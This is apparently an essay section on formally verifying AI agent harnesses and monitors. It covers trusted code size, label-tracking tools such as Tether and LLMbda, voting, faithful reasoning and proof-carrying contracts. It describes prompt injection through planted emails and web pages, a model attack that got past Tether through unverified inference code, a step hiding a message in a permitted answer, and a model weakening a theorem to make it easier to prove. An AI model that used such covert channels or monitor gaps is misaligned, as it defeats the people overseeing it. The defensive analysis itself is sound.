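Two of the monitors described earlier are much shorter than seL4, which has over 10,000 lines of code. Chinaei's has about 910 and Weng's prototype about 500. Neither count includes the Python interpreter or the operating system. Chinaei's count also leaves out the code that must send every tool call through the monitor, and Weng's leaves out the trusted path between the monitor and the user.

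A line count is also misleading if other software can change the code it covers. Zou and colleagues found several products whose protection runs in the same process as the agents. AIOS, for example, has a "kernel" that agents are supposed to call through a fixed interface, but agents hosted on its server share its process and can bypass the interface. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also runs in the same process as the agents it governs. A faulty library in such a process could overwrite the monitor's data, so every library loaded there is part of the TCB, however short the monitor is.

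Verified code should be counted differently, because a proof tool can check most of it for the reviewer. Garby and colleagues give the file and line number of each main theorem and definition in the Lean code for LLMbda. Adding the highest line number given for each of the 12 files shows that the code has at least 25,900 lines. More than 12,000 of these are in the file for a single lemma, and Lean checks them, so nobody has to do it by hand.

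A reviewer does have to understand what the theorems claim, which means reading the paper's 19 rules for running programs and its 29 rules for deciding when two states look the same to an observer. The reviewer can skip the 76 rules for the version that replaces hidden data with dummy values, because that version is used only in the proof.

### What a verified harness still trusts

LLMbda's theorems depend on Lean's proof checker and three standard axioms of Lean's logic. Lean can list the axioms any theorem uses, and a gap left in a proof would appear in that list as an extra axiom. To run the interpreter, a user must also trust Lean's compiler and runtime, the operating system and the processor.

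The proofs also leave out the code that makes the network call to the model, which is a larger gap. If this code kept a buffer between calls, a bug could add the end of S2's conversation to S3's request. The memo would then reach S3, and Lean would still accept every theorem.

Missing labels are another source of risk, because LLMbda treats unlabeled data as trusted and public. If a programmer forgets to mark the memo as secret, the interpreter will let it go anywhere. The firm's grid has a safer default, because a step cannot read a document unless someone has given it access.

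The proofs do remove some parts from the TCB. LLMbda needs a parser to turn the model's replies into code, but the secrecy theorem holds for any parser. A faulty parser might produce the wrong program, but that program could not leak a secret to an observer covered by the theorem.

Tether's task is harder because a shell command can do almost anything. Tether runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. From this record it infers a list of abstract actions of 11 possible kinds, such as "copy" and "upload". A policy engine written in Lean checks each action and updates the labels. Tether makes the command's effects permanent only if the engine allows every action. Suppose an agent copies a confidential memo into a public file called report.txt and then uploads that file. The copy gives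 report.txt the memo's label, so the engine refuses the upload. It would have allowed the same upload before the copy.

Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that adding permissive rules to a policy cannot override a rule that refuses an action, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. For the 24-rule policy in their experiments, they also proved seven guarantees, including that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network. The guarantees hold for any sequence of allowed actions, however long.

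All these proofs are about abstract actions. If the inference code misses a copy, the policy engine will correctly apply its rules to the wrong labels and allow the upload. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference code but did not verify it.

Tether also doesn't guarantee noninterference, because it examines one run at a time and noninterference is defined by comparing two. For example, a script could read the memo, then delete a public file only if the board's price is above 40 million. Tether resets a deleted file's label to the lowest level. Unless some rule prevents the deletion, anyone who finds the file missing learns something about the price, and no label records the leak.

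### A minimal harness for the firm's tree

The firm's tree has no shell commands or generated code, and the paths between its steps don't change during a run, so its harness doesn't need to track labels or infer what a command did. If the firm downloads the supplier's page before the run, no step needs web access either. The core of the harness could then be this loop, written in simplified Python.

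```
for step in ORDER:
    context = INTRO[step]
    for item in ALLOWED[step]:
        context += frame(item, store[item])
    reply = run_in_new_process(step, context)
    store.update(check(step, reply))
```

The names in capitals are tables that the firm fills in beforehand. ORDER lists the eight steps, counting R and S1 twice, and INTRO holds the standard instructions for each step. ALLOWED is the firm's grid, extended to cover questions and answers as well as documents. For instance, S2's row contains the memo and R's second question.

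The inner loop is the context assembler, which only joins permitted items. The "frame" function marks where each item begins and ends. The "check" function splits R's first reply into three questions and reduces S2's reply to one of its three permitted answers. Each step runs in a new process that ends after one reply, so nothing in memory carries over to the next step.

Fixed lists of answers don't suit every step. S1a can return a single number for the supplier's debts, but a useful summary of the supplier's claims must be free text, so S3 can still mislead R. Garby and colleagues found the same limit in their banking tasks, where a list could cover yes-or-no answers and categories but not account numbers.

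They also found that such a check is easy to get wrong in a system that tracks labels. If a program endorses an untrusted answer only after finding it on the list, the endorsement has no effect, because it depended on the untrusted answer. The program must instead endorse a copy first and release the copy only if it is on the list. The firm's loop avoids this problem because ALLOWED already determines where every answer goes.

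To verify the loop, the firm would need a specification that covers all of the following.

| Part | What the specification must state | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Permission table | Which documents, questions and answers enter each context, and that nothing else does | The firm filled in the table correctly |
| Assembler | The exact text it builds from each list of items, so that no item can imitate the boundary of another | Python runs the code as written |
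| Reply checker | The permitted replies for each step, what replaces any other reply, and which entries in the store a reply may change | The store returns what the checker wrote |
| Processes | What each new process receives, and that it ends after one reply | The operating system keeps processes apart |
| Schedule | The order, number and time limits of the steps | No step can tell how long earlier steps took |
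| Model service | The exact text that the harness sends | Each reply depends only on that text and fresh random draws |

It would also have to name the observers, since S3, the supplier and a person who reads the logs all see different things.

Without the entry about the store, "check" would let a reply change any entry. S3 could then overwrite the question meant for S2, and the supplier's page could steer S2 without breaking any rule in ALLOWED.

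The specification also has to define what happens when a step fails. Restarting the whole run after an invalid reply from S2 could still leak information, even though the supplier can no longer count visits to its page. R words its questions slightly differently in each run, and S2 could keep failing until its own question had a certain wording. If the wordings of R's questions tend to vary together, S2 would also influence the question that S3 receives. The checker should therefore fail closed, treating a late reply like an invalid one, and let the run continue.

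With this specification, a proof could follow the one for the tree theorem almost line by line. It would still depend on assumptions about Python, the operating system and the model service, which together contain far more code than the loop. The firm would also give up useful features. R could not ask follow-up questions, a step could not search for more documents, and a temporary fault at the model service would leave the firm without an answer.

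### Objections to verifying a harness

One objection is that a proof covers only the harms written into the specification. Tether's results illustrate the problem. It blocked all 344 attacks in the main test and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. But the test included only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, and Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks. In a separate analysis, they found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require a judgment about content, such as whether an agent's change to a file it was allowed to edit is harmful.

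The payment attack that succeeded against Randori is a similar case. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers had encountered the same kind of attack and placed it outside their threat model. Even a full proof of isolation would not stop R from giving bad advice in the firm's tree.

Supporters of verification can reply that a written specification makes some omissions easier to find. Tether lets a policy's author describe a bad outcome, such as secret data reaching the agent. A language model then looks for either a proof that no sequence of allowed actions leads to that outcome or a sequence that does. This can show that a policy fails to achieve its stated aim, but not that an aim is missing, so the objection still stands for harms that nobody thought to describe.

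Another objection is that proofs become outdated as programmers change their code. The reply to this objection is stronger, because if a change to verified code invalidates its proof, Lean rejects the proof the next time it checks it, whereas no such check detects an outdated security review.

Designers can also choose theorems that still hold after common changes. Garby and colleagues proved theirs for any parser, any suitable set of labels and any library of standard functions, so a developer can replace these without new proofs. Tether's seven guarantees hold whatever labels the files start with. If the firm proved a theorem for every possible ALLOWED table, it could add a document without a new proof.

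If the system needs to be faster, the code that runs may differ from the code covered by the proofs. Tether's prototype runs its policies directly in Lean. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a faster system could use a separate engine in a language such as Rust and compare it with the Lean version on test cases. The proofs would then apply only to the Lean version, and the evidence that the faster engine behaves the same way would come only from the tests.

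The most serious objection, which Sistla and colleagues' own tests support, is that the worst faults may lie below the verified layer. They first generated chains of file operations for which they knew the correct abstract actions, carried out each chain with randomly chosen real commands, and compared the policy engine's decisions. They then instructed a language model to get past Tether, and 40% of its attacks succeeded against the earliest version. The gaps were in the unverified inference code, which had overlooked, for example, hard links (second names for the same file). After two rounds of repairs no attacks succeeded, but this test covered only ten tasks and one attacking model.

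The same tests also suggest that partial verification is useful. Because the policy engine had a proof, the team could concentrate on the inference code, and each successful attack led them to a specific fault they could fix. Similarly, an explicit list of assumptions narrows what reviewers must check. For LLMbda, they can spend their time on the network code, the labels and the checks on tools, and rely on Lean to check the 25,900 lines. The list doesn't make the remaining parts safe, and the firm may be unable to inspect some of them, such as a model provider's servers.

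### Proofs written by language models

The information-flow proof for seL4 took 51 person-months, which is more work than most developers of agent harnesses could take on. Language models might reduce that work, and they are safe to use for it because a proof tool rejects an invalid proof however it was produced.

Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write the proofs of Tether's seven guarantees, and Lean checked them. Their result shows that a model can write proofs about a 24-rule policy. It doesn't show how much time the model saved, which would require comparing the hours people spent on the same proofs with and without a model. It also doesn't cover the systems code beneath the policy, where the team found the faults.

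People still have to read the theorems. Sistla and colleagues also used a model to draft and revise the policy. A model that is allowed to change the statement of a guarantee as well as its proof could weaken the statement to make it easier to prove, and Lean would accept the result.

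## Which guarantees hold whatever the steps do, and which depend on how they behave?

Designers claim that decomposition has other benefits besides isolation, such as accuracy, honesty and low cost. A claim is unconditional if it would still hold when the output of every step was replaced with the worst possible text. Otherwise, it is behaviour-dependent.

The worst text a step could write may depend on anything in that step's context, but on nothing else. Without this limit, R could write the board's top price into S3's question without having read the memo, and no claim about the memo's secrecy would hold. The steps may still follow a plan that an attacker made for all of them before the run.

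| Claim about the firm's tree | Does it hold for the worst text? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Only S2 can read the memo | Yes | Permission table, assembler, memory store |
| The memo does not influence S3's context | Yes | The same parts, a fixed schedule, and a model service that carries nothing from S2 to S3 |
| S2's answer carries at most 1.58 bits about the memo | Yes | The reply checker |
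| No step can cause an action outside a permitted list | Yes | The code that carries out actions, with no other way to act |
| A run never exceeds a fixed cost | Yes | Limits on calls, context length and answer length |
| The sub-answers are true | No | Accurate steps |
| The sub-questions cover what matters | No | Good judgment by R and S1 |
| S1's summary reflects what S1a and S1b found | No | A careful and honest S1 |
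| S2's answer contains no hidden message | No | An honest S2 |

The cost limit holds only if the harness enforces it. If the firm allows eight calls per run and cuts off each answer at 2,000 tokens, the steps can write at most 16,000 tokens. Steps can also be slow, and replacing their text does not test for that, so the firm needs a time limit too.

S2 can send the hidden message even though it has only three permitted answers. It could answer "unclear" whenever the board's price was above 40 million, and the reply checker would accept it. The checker limits how much S2 can reveal, but it doesn't control what the answer means to someone who knows this code.

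### Why isolation does not make answers correct

Isolation limits which steps a mistake can affect, but it doesn't prevent a step from making one. If S1a misreads the accounts, its figure can't affect S2 or S3, but it still goes to S1 and then to R, as the firm intended. Isolation can even keep a mistake from being caught. With S1a's answer, S1b might have flagged the debts as implausible for a company with such low sales, but it never receives that answer.

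Small error rates also add up. Suppose each of the six steps is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the recommendation. The chance that all six are right is 0.98⁶, or about 88.6%. If R and S1 count twice, as in the tree theorem, the figure is 0.98⁸, or about 85.1%.

If the steps' errors aren't independent, the six-step figure could be anywhere from 88%, if no two steps ever make mistakes in the same run, to 98%, if all six always fail together. As with a model's routing decisions, none of these figures applies under attack.

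### A million steps without an error

Voting can greatly reduce errors under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A separate model call chose each move. It received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

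For each move, the harness kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and suppose that all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. If p is above one half, the chance of getting all s moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With p at 99% and no voting, a run would fail after about 100 moves on average. The formula gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error at k = 3, and a 98.9% chance at k = 4. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

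The system used k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model whose shorter answers were wrong about once in 1,000 times. The harness discarded any answer that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens, since the model's reasoning had often gone wrong by then. The system made every move correctly.

The formula assumes that the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. If the right answer has a 40% chance against a single wrong answer, voting with k = 3 cuts that chance to about 23%. The formula also assumes independent errors, and the evidence on this is mixed. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both runs. In the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict, especially when the harness accepted long answers and repaired malformed ones.

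Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers Meyerson and colleagues publish, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and so proposed an illegal move. Two of these answers proposed the same move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the harness counted them as different answers. If the positions had matched, the wrong move would have come closer to winning the vote.

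By the sorting test, the absence of errors depends on how the steps behave. In the firm's tree, voting would protect little against a planted instruction, because every copy of S3 would read the same page and might give the same false answer. The published voting procedure also sets no maximum number of votes, so the harness would keep calling a model forever if its answers never agreed. A fixed limit would bound the number of calls however the model behaved, but the vote might then end without a winner.

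Hanoi also suits voting unusually well because two correct answers match exactly, whereas two good summaries of the supplier's claims almost never would. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the result would then depend on that model too. They also supplied the strategy for Hanoi, so no step had to work out what to ask. In a preliminary test, they had models split up multiplication problems as well as solve them, with votes at each stage. This system solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones.

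### Isolated sub-questions and faithful reasoning

Designers also claim that decomposition makes a model's reasoning easier to trust. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether isolated sub-questions make reasoning more faithful.

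The team compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. With chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step in one context. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote sub-questions and answered them, still in one context. With factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a fresh context, as in a question-decomposition tree.

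Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used indirect measures. They cut the reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. If it rarely does, the model is probably ignoring its own reasoning. They also added misleading hints, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell. The model never mentioned these hints in its reasoning, so a large drop suggests that the reasoning left out something that influenced the answer.

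| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when a user suggested a wrong answer, in points | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Isolation therefore improved measured faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about four points. In some of the failures, the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and asked it again unchanged, which may explain the drop in accuracy. A second kind of hint, in which the correct answer to every worked example was "A", had little effect on any of the three methods.

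If R really relies on its sub-answers, a wrong sub-answer is more likely to make the recommendation wrong. Faithful reasoning helps a person find the mistake afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

The protection against hints also depended on how the steps behaved. The step that wrote the sub-questions received the user's suggestion and could have repeated it in any of them. The final step also received the suggestion, which may explain why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points.

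These results come from one early model. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not know whether training a model to decompose questions would remove the loss of accuracy. In 2026, Yang and colleagues trained recursive models whose accuracy suggests that it can, at least on some tasks, but does not establish whether such training preserves faithfulness.

### Answers that ordinary code can check

Some correct answers come with evidence that a small program can check. The program can then reject every wrong answer, so any answer it accepts is correct, whatever the steps write.

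*ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai et al., 2026) does this for proofs about cryptography. Its system is a kind of question-decomposition tree in which one model, the decomposer, splits a theorem into smaller statements called lemmas. Other models try to prove the lemmas, while an orchestrator, which is ordinary code, starts new attempts and stops hopeless ones. If an attempt fails, the decomposer may split the lemma further or change it. The proof assistant EasyCrypt checks every step.

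When an attempt succeeds, the harness writes the proof into the source file and has EasyCrypt recompile the file from scratch. The harness rejects the proof if any "admit" commands remain, because these tell EasyCrypt to accept a statement without proof. In the experiments, the decomposer could not change the main theorem or the definitions it had received, which stopped it from making the theorem easier to prove. A mistake by the models or the orchestrator can therefore waste time but cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

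The TCB still includes EasyCrypt, the final check and the code that protects the theorem. The system has about 89,000 lines of code, most of which can fail without making a false result look proved. About 3,000 of those lines extend EasyCrypt and belong to the TCB if the final check uses the extended version.

The checker, EasyCrypt, does not guarantee that the models will find a proof. ShannonProver built a complete proof for ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption scheme that protects web traffic, in about five hours for about $420. On another scheme, CMAC, it worked from lemmas experts had already written. EasyCrypt accepted proofs for 304 of the 333 statements in the original development, but the main security theorem was among the 29 left unfinished. People also had to write the definition of security, and EasyCrypt cannot check whether that definition captures what users need.

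This method works only when a program can decide whether an answer is correct from the answer and its evidence. The firm can partly apply it to the supplier's debts. S1a could return a figure with a page number, and the harness could look up that page in its own copy of the accounts and reject any figure that does not appear there. This would guarantee that any accepted figure appears on the cited page, whatever S1a does, but whether that figure is the supplier's total debt would still depend on S1a choosing the right line.

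Omissions are harder to catch. If S1a's task is to list every loan and add them up, code can check the addition but cannot tell whether S1a left out a loan, unless the accounts are in a format that code can read completely. No such evidence exists for checking the answer to "should we buy this supplier?" A language model could grade the recommendation, but the guarantee would then depend on the grader's accuracy.

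### Contracts that require a proof for each action

Checkable proofs can also control what an agent does. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an agent must attach to every tool call a proof that the call cannot break an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is valid.

In the main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send a passport only to the consulate, and requires a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every hotel. When a planted email contains instructions to send the passport to another address, the Airlock blocks the call because no valid proof exists for it. This protection doesn't depend on the Airlock detecting the attack.

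To state what the agent must prove, let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to an agreed model of the tool, a call with input i that starts in state s might pass through state s′. The agent must prove that

(there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′)) and (for every s′, D(i, s, s′) ⟹ C(s′))

for every state s that satisfies the contract and is consistent with what the agent can see. The second part covers the states during the call as well as the final one. The first part excludes calls that the model does not describe at all, because the second would otherwise be true of them for lack of any s′ to test. Since the world may change while the Airlock checks a proof, the proof must also cover the changes that could happen in a limited period before the call.

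Ciliberto and colleagues prove, under four assumptions, that the contract holds at every moment from its start to its close, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits.

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

- The models of the tools include every state that a permitted call could really reach.

- The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies it, and keeps it satisfied between the agent's calls.

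- The Airlock runs as specified.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent, so the result passes the sorting test. The second is probably the hardest to justify. If a hotel charges a fee that the booking tool's model leaves out, the agent can exceed the budget even with a valid proof.

A contract can also make a guarantee depend on behaviour. No formula can define a good hotel, so the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to accept its verdict. The Airlock guarantees that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but whether the hotel deserves that rating depends on the expert. A hotel might fool the expert by planting instructions in its own reviews. The Airlock records each verdict, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one.

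Requiring a proof to cover every state consistent with the agent's view also keeps refusals from revealing what other agents have spent. In Sterling's design, an agent could work out how much others had spent from a central component's refusals. Here, an agent that can't see the others' spending can't prove that its own payment fits the budget, so the Airlock refuses the payment however much they have spent. As a result, the Airlock will also block some payments that would have been safe.

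For the firm's tree, a contract could require that S3 never receives the memo. Like Tether's policies, it could not directly require that the memo never influences S3, because it covers only one run at a time. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract, so it would need further work to cover a whole tree.

### Comparing an agent with a reference agent

Noninterference is too strict for some useful agents. Suppose an assistant answers emailed meeting requests with its user's free times. Anyone who writes to it learns something about the calendar, as intended, but noninterference would forbid this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted text.

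An agent leaks if two runs with different secrets look different to an attacker who supplied the same text in both. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever it leaks the difference between two secrets, the reference agent can leak it too. The attacker may supply other text to the reference agent, as long as both of that agent's runs get the same text.

Suppose an email instructs the assistant to send the calendar, and it does. The attack succeeds, but the assistant is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have learned the same information with a genuine meeting request. If the email also makes the assistant send a password-reset code, the assistant is no longer relatively secure, because no email could make the reference agent send that code.

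Dongol proves that a simple defence called a fence provides relative security for any plan. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could use. The proof assumes that each planted instruction causes only one tool call and that the model follows these instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. It does not cover a model whose compliance depends on a secret. The result therefore holds for a very wide range of behaviour but fails the sorting test, because the worst possible model could reveal the secret through the timing of its compliance.

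The verdict also depends on what the attacker can observe. Suppose the user approves the exact wording of one reply, and a planted instruction then makes the agent try to send a secret. The monitor allows this only if the secret matches the approved reply. An attacker who sees only the messages receives the same reply either way, so the agent is relatively secure. But the reply arrives one step earlier when the two match, so an attacker who can time it learns whether the secret matches the approved reply.

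*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) applies the comparison to an agent's actions. An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can only make it take sequences of actions that the reference agent could also have taken, given the same trusted inputs. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. If the invoice contains the instruction "change the payee to Mallory" and the agent obeys, relative integrity still holds, because the reference agent would also have paid Mallory if the attacker had named her as the payee. If the invoice makes the agent send Mallory an extra payment, relative integrity fails, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice.

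By this standard, the payment attack that succeeded against Randori would not count as a failure, because the plan was to pay whatever the file requested. The user would still have lost the money. Dongol accepts this and blames the plan, which both agents share.

An agent can pass both tests and still be vulnerable. In a published attack on Secret Network, which runs private financial contracts on protected hardware, the attacker simulated a transfer without completing it and learned whether the sender could afford the amount. The reference system reveals this when it completes a transfer, and it can also leave a transfer incomplete, so there is a matching run for each test. But no single run both reveals this and leaves the transfer incomplete. Dongol therefore defines a stronger property, relative robustness, which requires the same runs to match both the leak and the actions.

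These definitions measure only what an attack adds. A monitor that refuses every request makes any agent relatively secure, because the reference agent can't do anything either. The firm would have to test separately whether the agent completes its tasks. The security theorem also doesn't cover systems with several agents, so it does not yet apply to a tree.

### Writing a mixed claim

Many useful claims have one part that holds whatever the steps do and another that depends on how they behave. A designer can show both by first stating what holds for the worst possible text, then stating what must be true of the steps for the rest to follow.

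| Claim as a designer might put it | What holds whatever the steps write | What the steps must do |
|---|---|---|
| "S2 reveals only whether the price is within the limits" | S2's answer carries at most 1.58 bits about the memo | S2 chooses its answer for the stated reason |
| "S1a reports the supplier's total debt" | The figure appears on the page that S1a cites | S1a picks the right line |
| "The agent books only good hotels" | Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 | The expert rates hotels well |
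| "Voting removes errors" | The winning answer led by k votes, within a limit on calls | The right answer is the likeliest, and errors are nearly independent |

A reader cannot tell from the first column what would happen if a step misbehaved. A single percentage has the same problem. "The memo is 99% secure" could mean that S2 follows its instructions in 99% of runs, or that an attacker who tries 100 wordings will probably succeed.

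For the firm's outside adviser, a full version might read as follows.

R's recommendation carries at most 1.58 bits of information about the memo, whatever the steps write. This limit assumes that the permission table, assembler, memory store and reply checker work, and that the memo can reach R only through S2's answer. If S2 also follows its instructions, the recommendation reveals nothing about the memo except whether the purchase is within the board's limits. In tests with no attacker, S2 followed its instructions on 490 of 500 invented memos.

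The test results in this example are invented, but a real claim needs the same details. With the number of tests, readers can judge how reliable the 98% is, and with the phrase "no attacker present", they know not to apply it to a hostile memo.
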